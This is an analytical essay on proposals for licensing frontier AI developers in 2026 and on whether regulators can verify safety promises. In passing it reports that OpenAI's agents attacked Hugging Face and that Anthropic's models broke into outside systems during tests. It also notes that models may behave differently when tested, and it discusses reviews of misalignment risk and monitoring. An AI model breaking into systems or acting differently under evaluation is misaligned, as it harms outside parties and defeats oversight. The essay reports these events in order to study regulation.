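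Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in Trump's White House, argued that this amounted to licensing without known requirements. Whether it was licensing and whether its requirements were unknown are separate questions.

The government did not license the whole industry. The June order created no general duty to get approval, and the reviews were voluntary. But the order's disclaimer applied only to the order and did not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports. A company that cannot sell a model until officials lift a restriction needs their permission in practice, which meets the broad federal definition of a license. Ball was therefore right about the models that Washington restricted. Other developers' position was less certain. They could legally release a model without asking, but a careful company would ask first after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

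His argument about the requirements was stronger. A utility that applies for a permit can read the statute, see what earlier applicants had to prove and appeal a refusal. An AI developer had no public standard for how dangerous a model could be before the government stepped in, or for what safeguards would satisfy officials.

### What has changed since

The government has since written down more of its requirements, but it has not made them public. On August 4 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the new review framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Their objection was reasonable,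 because a company that does not know the standard may spend money on the wrong tests while its larger rivals prepare for the right ones.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Officials could reasonably withhold parts of it, such as the exact questions they use to test whether a model can help build a weapon. Developers could train models to pass published questions, and the questions themselves might contain dangerous information. But this does not justify hiding the procedure, because the government could say which models it wants to review, how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal without revealing the tests.

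The September accord made some expectations public, including outside audits and board oversight, but it does not specify what a company gets for meeting them. The Cato Institute asks whether a good audit would protect a developer from government action, and whether the penalty for falling short would be a fine or another export restriction. The accord does not settle either question, and it does not cover companies that did not sign it.

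This uncertainty weakens the incentive to invest in safety, just as arbitrary punishment does. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to a developer. The company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government will block the release if it skips extra safety work, and a 20 percent chance even if it does the work. The work then reduces its expected loss by $100 million, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. If the government published its conditions and reliably approved companies that met them, the risk after doing the work might fall to 2 percent. The company would then be willing to spend up to $280 million, even though the penalty would be no harsher.

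## What would an AI license give and demand under the proposals now on the table?

By the summer of 2026, the US government was holding back some AI models without publishing its conditions. Developers, advocacy groups and members of Congress have since proposed conditions. Most of their plans offer developers market access or legal protection, but none of the main ones guarantees a financial return. Several would not create a license in the strict sense, because developers could release a model without first getting permission.

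### Licenses to build and licenses to sell

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues distinguished two possible kinds of license in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), and later plans build on that distinction. A deployment license would let a company release a model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards. A development license would be required earlier, before the company trained the model. Anderljung and colleagues compared these licenses to the permissions governments require in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing, and thought them justified only for the riskiest models.

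The timing of a license matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when a deployment license would not yet have applied. Timing also affects how freely the agency can decide. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model and then applies to sell it. A refusal would destroy most of that investment, so the agency would face heavy pressure to approve. The developer would fear that the agency might use the threat of refusal to demand new concessions once the money was spent. A decision before training would avoid both problems, but the agency would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

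### An agency that could block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of airliner before airlines can fly them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that qualified third parties should have to test frontier models, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

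Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to follow a published safety framework, report on their risks every six months, and give an outside evaluator access to their best models and unredacted reports. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue.

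The details are less like the FAA than the comparison suggests. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes an agency that could block models from its first day, but Anthropic says legislators could begin with lighter powers. Its main option lets the agency act only after it finds one of four violations:

- the developer has not completed the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
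- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that safeguards had not removed.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Legislators could also require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. The second limit would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but a careless company would then gain a lot from having a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Legislators who adopt the second limit should also adopt random assignment.

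### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, 2026. It takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as its model. FINRA is a private organization that most American stockbrokers must join and pay for. It can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

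The AI version would have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board and would get most of its money from industry. It would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for assessment up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

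In the voluntary stage, a developer's only incentive to join would be the prestige of the title "Frontier Lab", which Google and OpenAI hardly need. The mandatory stage would be a real license, but Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to make them compulsory. If the industry-funded body decided, its members could keep the scheme voluntary for years. A statute could prevent this by setting a date for the mandatory stage to begin.

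Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

### Tests without a veto

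OpenAI now proposes much less than the licensing agency Altman described in 2023. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI had the staff to evaluate only four models a quarter and developers submitted ten, six could be released without evaluation.

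Developers would still have to publish the evaluation's findings and say how they had responded. A bad report could drive away customers or help someone who later sued the developer. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized evaluation. In return, developers would get a single set of federal rules that overrode state laws on the same risks.

Khan (2026) sees a problem with the order of these steps in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint. Congress could override state laws at once, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. Developers might then spend years without working state or federal rules. She also notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than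 the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI wants. The simplest remedy would be to keep state laws in force until CAISI has shown it can do the work.

The blueprint, published a month before the Hugging Face attack, asks companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI had not released all the models involved in the attack, so a law with that wording might not have required a report.

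Altman also proposed an international body in a July 1 *Financial Times* article. It would set standards, analyze risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The proposal is modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but depends on governments to punish violations.

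The privilege the forum offers is access to advanced AI, which gives it influence over those who need to buy that access. It would have much less influence over an American developer that already owns the technology, unless Washington agreed to keep rule-breakers out of the market. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to a similar offer that AI executives made to G7 leaders. It recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them.

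### A federal floor that rises

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own safety frameworks, as California requires, but each framework would have to meet federal standards. The government would review those standards regularly and could never reduce the margin of safety they provide.

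If one developer showed that a stronger precaution worked, the government could require it of everyone in the next review. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises. It could also discourage a developer from revealing a costly precaution that it might later have to keep using. But its rivals would have to pay for the same precaution, so a company already ahead on safety might welcome the rule.

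Government examiners would work much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams do at the largest banks. They would check whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private firms might later take over some of the compliance checks, but only government examiners would judge the framework itself. Developers would pay for private examinations through a fund run by the regulator, so that examiners would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. The plan also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

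In an emergency, designated senior officials could halt development or use of a model, or recall it. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a sensible compromise between acting quickly and protecting developers from arbitrary punishment.

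ARI offers developers little in exchange. A developer that followed the federal rules would also satisfy any state rules that were no stricter, and clear standards would replace the federal government's improvised ones. But developers would get no immunity, and states could set stricter rules. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

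Dean Ball's plan comes closest to California's wildfire certificates. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who met a body's standards would receive a safe harbor from claims over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. A fraud victim, for example, could still sue the fraudster but not the certified developer whose model wrote the fake invoices.

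The certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards, and a developer that acted recklessly or deceitfully would also lose it. The government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations. Developers certified by that company would then presumably need a new certifier to stay protected.

How much influence this gives a certifier depends on how likely courts are to hold developers liable. Suppose a developer expects a 2 percent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over misuse. Protection is then worth an average of $100 million a year, so the developer would pay $40 million a year to meet the certifier's standards. If courts were ten times less likely to hold developers liable, protection would be worth only $10 million a year and the developer would not seek certification. A safe harbor therefore works only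 if developers face a serious risk of liability, and American courts have decided few cases on whether AI developers are responsible for what their customers do.

The safe harbor would also reduce developers' fear of lawsuits, which gives them a reason to prevent misuse. Ball's plan makes sense if a certifier can identify good precautions better than a court could after an accident. If it can't, the public loses some deterrence and gets only paperwork in return, which was the risk with California's certificates. Competing certifiers might also attract business by being lenient. Anthropic and ARI both reject a safe harbor for companies that comply. OpenAI opposes a "blanket" one, which doesn't rule out a narrower version.

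### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any of these ideas into law by early December 2026. Three House and Senate proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Independent organizations would evaluate the models.
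- A draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.
- A revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also rely on independent organizations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR is the only full licensing system of the three proposals, but Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. SAFE's main weakness is that most of its rules would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

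The bills also show that opinion on overriding state laws has shifted quickly. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden them. None of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents in structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These limits could defeat the bill's purpose, since they seem to exclude the Hugging Face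 breach, which began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January and may get help from some Republicans. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted rules that might slow the industry, so a licensing law would require him to change his mind or Congress to override his veto.

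### Has anyone proposed the full utility bargain?

No prominent plan for AI offers developers the full regulatory compact, which gives a utility an exclusive territory and a regulated return. Writers who compare AI to a public utility usually want developers to take on a utility's duties without receiving its guaranteed income. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that governments should borrow tools from the law of utilities and other networks, such as separating a company's lines of business, requiring it to treat customers equally, and creating public alternatives.

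Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework rather than an introduced bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out its terms. AI companies would need a federal charter and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would handle smaller ones. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need approval before release.

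This plan asks much more of developers than the others and offers them only permission to operate. National banks get more from their charters, including access to federal deposit insurance, which helps them attract customers. Approval by Congress would also make each large company's future a political decision. The old city franchises had the same weakness, and officials sometimes used it to extract money. An independent authority with published criteria would be a safer choice for companies of every size.

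Developers have come closer to asking for utility-style financial support than their safety plans suggest. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. She withdrew the remark that night, and Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. But in an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had asked for a tax credit to be widened to cover AI data centers, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for companies that make the equipment.

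Some federal credit already supports AI indirectly. The Energy Department agreed in November 2025 to lend Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. The government could have used such a loan to ask for promises about AI safety, but Constellation did not develop frontier models.

A loan guarantee would be a poor way to keep control of a developer. Suppose the government guaranteed $50 billion of a developer's debt, cutting its interest rate by two percentage points. The company would save $1 billion a year and would probably accept strict safety conditions in return. But the government could not withdraw the guarantee later without cheating the lenders. If a regulator then banned the company's main model and the company defaulted with assets worth $20 billion, taxpayers would owe the remaining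 $30 billion. That risk would give the government a financial reason to forgive the developer's safety violations.

A purchase commitment would work better, because the government could stop buying, but the sums so far are small. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would be less than 1 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion annually.

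### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He counted control over who may enter the market among the things an established industry wants from the state. Critics made the same argument against the AI plans in 2026. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The companies with the most money are also lobbying hardest for regulation.

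The critics have a good argument that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If testing, audits and reports cost $25 million a year, a developer with revenue of $25 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $500 million spends 5 percent.

Supporters reply that their rules would apply only to companies that can afford them. The original FRONTIER Act had several tiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish information and report incidents. It would need a safety framework and an annual audit only if it also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to spare "smaller innovators"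 from red tape.

Thresholds protect most startups, but Khan objects that an audit still works as a "tollbooth" when a startup tries to enter the frontier tier. Khan adds that the effect depends on where the threshold sits and who pays. The criticism is fair, but the government could address it by paying for a new developer's first evaluation or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

The large companies may also have a legitimate reason to want rules, since a rule that applies to everyone keeps a careful developer from losing customers to a rival that tests less. The plans would not fix prices or limit the number of developers, so they would give incumbents less protection than the early utility commissions gave electric companies.

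A regulator can also serve an industry by demanding too little of it. Hassabis's standards body is the most vulnerable to this, because developers would fund it and help write its first tests. Hassabis wants it to write its own secret tests later, but that would help only if it could hire and keep enough people who understood the technology. Khan points out that a public agency changing binding rules would have to invite comments and give reasons, which makes quiet influence harder. ARI also proposes limiting how much an examiner can earn from one developer and restricting staff moves between the two. Legislators should include such protections in any plan that relies on private evaluators.

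### Can licensing work if anyone can build a model?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing isn't feasible because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. To keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, a government would have to stop every unlicensed developer, including those abroad. They also think that concentrating AI in a few licensed companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. They would rather strengthen defenses against attacks, such as email filters and computer security.

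Anthropic and ARI partly accept the point about cost in their newer plans. Both expect computing thresholds to become less reliable and want to add measures of what a model can do. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years, and many more companies could then build it.

Licensing can still be useful with a more modest aim. A license could require the few companies with the most capable models to test them properly, and give others time to fix the weaknesses those models can exploit. It could not stop the same abilities from spreading later. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that a license is no substitute for better defenses, but their argument does not justify leaving the largest developers unsupervised in the meantime.

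### What would happen to open models?

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious agency would therefore demand stronger evidence before approving an open model, and might never approve one near the frontier. That would remove a source of cheap competition for the licensed companies and raise the entry barrier further.

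The plans treat open models unevenly. Hassabis's plan would cover open frontier models from any country and exempt those behind the frontier, so most open developers would be exempt as long as they stayed behind. But the US government would have little power over a foreign developer that sold nothing in the United States, beyond telling American companies not to host its model. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) covered the growing support for Hassabis's idea. The same newsletter covered Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had startled the industry.

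Rules based on income have the opposite problem. A company that gave its models away and spent $900 million a year on research would fall outside Anthropic's thresholds, however dangerous its models were. ARI's test, based on computing and training costs, would probably cover it. Ball's safe harbor could be especially valuable to open developers, who can't see what their users do, but only if certifiers didn't require them to monitor those users.

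### How much leverage would each plan leave the regulator?

A regulator that can withhold permission to sell a model has far more leverage than today's state fines provide. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $2 billion a year. A three-month delay would then cost the developer $500 million, and a 4 percent chance of that delay would cost $20 million on average, as much as 20 maximum fines in California.

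The threat to refuse a new model is also easier to carry out than a threat to close a water company, because customers can keep using the model they already depend on. Recalling a model that hospitals or banks have built into their systems would be much harder.

The proposals differ on who has to prove what, which determines whether a model can be sold when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, or the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, a model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough. Under Anthropic's main option, the developer could sell the model until the agency established a violation. Clear approval standards and a right of appeal would matter most under a full license, because an official could block a company by doing nothing.

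Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government could enforce safety commitments only through publicity, its purchasing decisions and some unspecified penalties. Under Ball's proposal, the certifiers' leverage would depend on the courts.

| Plan | Privilege | Promise | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Continued permission to sell | Test for four risks and publish the results | Outside evaluators and a federal agency | Fines based on revenue, or a ban on new releases |
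| Hassabis | Prestige at first, later access to the US market | Submit models before release, and later pass the tests | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| OpenAI's blueprint | One federal rulebook and eligibility for federal use | Undergo evaluations and audits, and publish the findings | CAISI and private assessors | Unspecified penalties, with no power to block a release |
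| Altman's forum | Access to advanced AI | Follow international standards | A US-led forum | Loss of access |
| ARI | Continued permission to sell, and credit toward equivalent state rules | Meet a rising federal standard | Government examiners | Penalties, or an emergency halt |
| Ball | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Meet a private certifier's standards | Certifiers licensed by the government | Loss of the protection |
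| MONITOR Act | Permission to release a model | Pass an evaluation | Independent organizations and a federal regulator | No permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Continued permission to sell | Meet federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | A blocked release, and liability for harm |
| Jayapal's charter | Permission to operate for ten years | Prevent public harm and keep AI systems separate from infrastructure | A federal charter authority | Refusal of a new charter, or a forced separation |

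## Can a regulator tell whether an AI safety promise has been kept?

Every licensing plan for AI depends on someone finding out whether the developer kept its promises. It is easy to tell whether a company has published its safety framework, but if it promised to keep the risk of a catastrophe low, even its own researchers may disagree about whether it has done so.

### Knowing and proving

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what they can verify, meaning prove to a court. An inspector in a developer's office may watch a team rush through a three-week test in four days. The inspector and the team both know the test was poor. But if the license requires only "appropriate testing", the developer can find an expert to testify that four days was enough, and a judge may have no good reason to disagree.

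If a court has to uphold the penalty, the regulator must both notice a breach and prove it, so p, the chance of detection in the earlier condition for compliance, is the product of two chances. The earlier example put p at 40 percent. Suppose that regulator notices 80 percent of breaches and can prove half of those it notices. It could improve either figure:

| Change | Breaches noticed | Share it can prove | p | Chance of revocation needed |
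|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 40% | 47.5% |
| More inspectors | 100% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Clearer license terms | 80% | 90% | 72% | About 20% |

In this example, inspectors who noticed every breach would achieve less than clearer terms, which would probably also cost less.

A law could instead let the agency act on what the inspector saw, without proving a specific breach, but that would increase the risk of arbitrary punishment.

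### Which promises are easiest to check?

The table ranks six kinds of promise from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Nothing appears by the due date | Whether the contents are any good |
| Run a named test | Computer logs | Whether the test can find the danger |
| Spend a set sum or share of computing power on safety | Accounts and usage records | Whether the work was really about safety |
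| Report incidents | A late report of a known incident | Incidents that nobody has found |
| Withhold a model past a danger threshold | A release after a result above the threshold | Bad measurements and moved thresholds |
| Keep risk "low" | Almost nothing short of a disaster | Most of what matters |

Logs can show that a developer ran a test, but the result depends on how the test was run. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that scores can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. A license should therefore specify the version of the test and how to run it. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

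Promises to devote resources to safety need equally careful definitions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It broke up the team working on this less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount it promised would be only 2 percent of its computing power once that had grown tenfold. A license would also have to define safety research, because work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

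Promises to report incidents are harder to check because a regulator can't tell that a report is late unless it knows an incident happened. The developer may not know either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but had overlooked other transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found a fourth case, from January, only after they began gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

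California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a developer can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for incidents. A license should require regular searches as well as reports, along with checks that safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months. A routine check of the filters' coverage could have found the gap much sooner.

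A developer that promises to withhold a model past a threshold usually sets the threshold and makes the measurement itself, however precise the promise sounds. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

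METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When the measurement is this uncertain, a regulator could not prove that a model had crossed the threshold. A license could instead set the threshold well below the point of danger and require the developer to prove that its model had not crossed it.

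### What does "low" risk mean?

A promise to keep risk low is the most important one on the list and the hardest to enforce. A developer that runs a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Over those ten years, a regulator that waited for a disaster would probably see no difference between this developer and a much safer one.

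A regulator could instead examine the developer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, on a chain of judgments. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden abilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations. If such misalignment existed, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk low, up from "very low" in February. Two careful experts could assign quite different probabilities to these terms, and a court could not determine which was right.

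Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

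METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

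The reason for a low risk rating affects how long a regulator can rely on it. If the rating is low because the model has limited abilities, it may be wrong for the model's successor, even if the developer takes the same precautions. A regulator should therefore ask for separate judgments of what harm a model could do and how well the safeguards would prevent it.

METR had found more basic faults in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the survey alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. An outside reviewer can evidently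 find errors in a risk report even when nobody can prove whether the risk is low.

### Turning a vague promise into a license term

In its 2026 safety framework, Anthropic said it would "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive, public outside reviews of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change the framework at any time, and calls it a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic did arrange METR's reviews, but it could have arranged none and still said it was working towards the practice.

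A license could replace that sentence with this one:

> By June 30 and December 31 each year, the licensee shall publish a risk report and a review of it by an evaluator the agency has assigned. The licensee shall give the evaluator the unredacted report, all underlying test records, and private interviews with any employee the evaluator names. If the licensee misses a deadline, it may not release a new model until it has published both documents, unless the agency certifies that the evaluator caused the delay.

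Anyone can check whether both documents are public. The deadline is a set date, the developer does not choose the inspector, and the ban on releases begins automatically. The automatic ban makes it harder for officials to spare the developer, because they would have to certify publicly that the evaluator was at fault instead of quietly doing nothing. This exception protects a developer from losing months of sales because of a slow evaluator.

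A developer could meet this term even if the reviewer concluded that its model was dangerous. The license would therefore need a second term giving the agency, say, 30 days to decide whether to restrict the model after the reviewer reported a serious danger. That decision would still require judgment, but the developer could no longer prevent it by avoiding a review.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin mostly with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and add specific rules as they learn more. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. That is a good reason not to write today's safety tests into statute. It applies less to a duty to undergo inspection, because a government can say who must see which records before it knows exactly what a safe model looks like.

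### When measured work displaces other work

Even a well-written term can make safety worse if it rewards only the work that officials can count. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get better scores, but teachers may spend less time on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests do not measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding the one task it can measure.

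Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff. Some run the tests named in its license, and the rest look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The agency offers to cut the annual license fee by $20 million if the company doubles its testing, so the company moves 40 people from the second group to the first.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staff running named tests | 40 | 80 |
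| Staff looking for unknown dangers | 60 | 20 |
| Average harm prevented by tests | $400 million | $500 million |
| Average harm prevented by the search | $600 million | $250 million |
| Total harm prevented | $1 billion | $750 million |

If the company bears 5 percent of any harm, the move costs it $12.5 million a year on average. It still gains $7.5 million overall, while total harm rises by $250 million. An agency that looked only at the number of tests would think the policy had worked.

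The regulator could require a minimum amount of testing and offer no reward for more. It could also run the named tests itself, at the developer's expense, and leave the company's staff free to search for other problems. Holmström and Milgrom similarly suggested assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The problem would also shrink if the company hired 40 new testers instead of moving existing staff, but experienced safety researchers are scarce.

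The choice of measure also affects how models behave. Anthropic warns that a model could score well on a test of refusals by refusing every question about suicide, while failing to direct a person in crisis to help. California's utilities had a similar incentive to perfect the paperwork for their wildfire certificates.

### Who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who publishes?

METR would have found it harder to criticize Anthropic's report if it had depended on Anthropic for income. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering, so a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing that access.

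The companies also choose their reviewers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and is now developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
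- Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some information, but the evaluator can object in public.
- Those at the third level have similar publication rights and see roughly what an employee would.

Only METR has the third level of access. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Embedded evaluators can notice problems that a company would not think to report. But they may come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so a regulator should rotate them.

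Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. That rule is sensible, but it leaves another conflict of interest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. SecureBio may be completely honest, but this gives it a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

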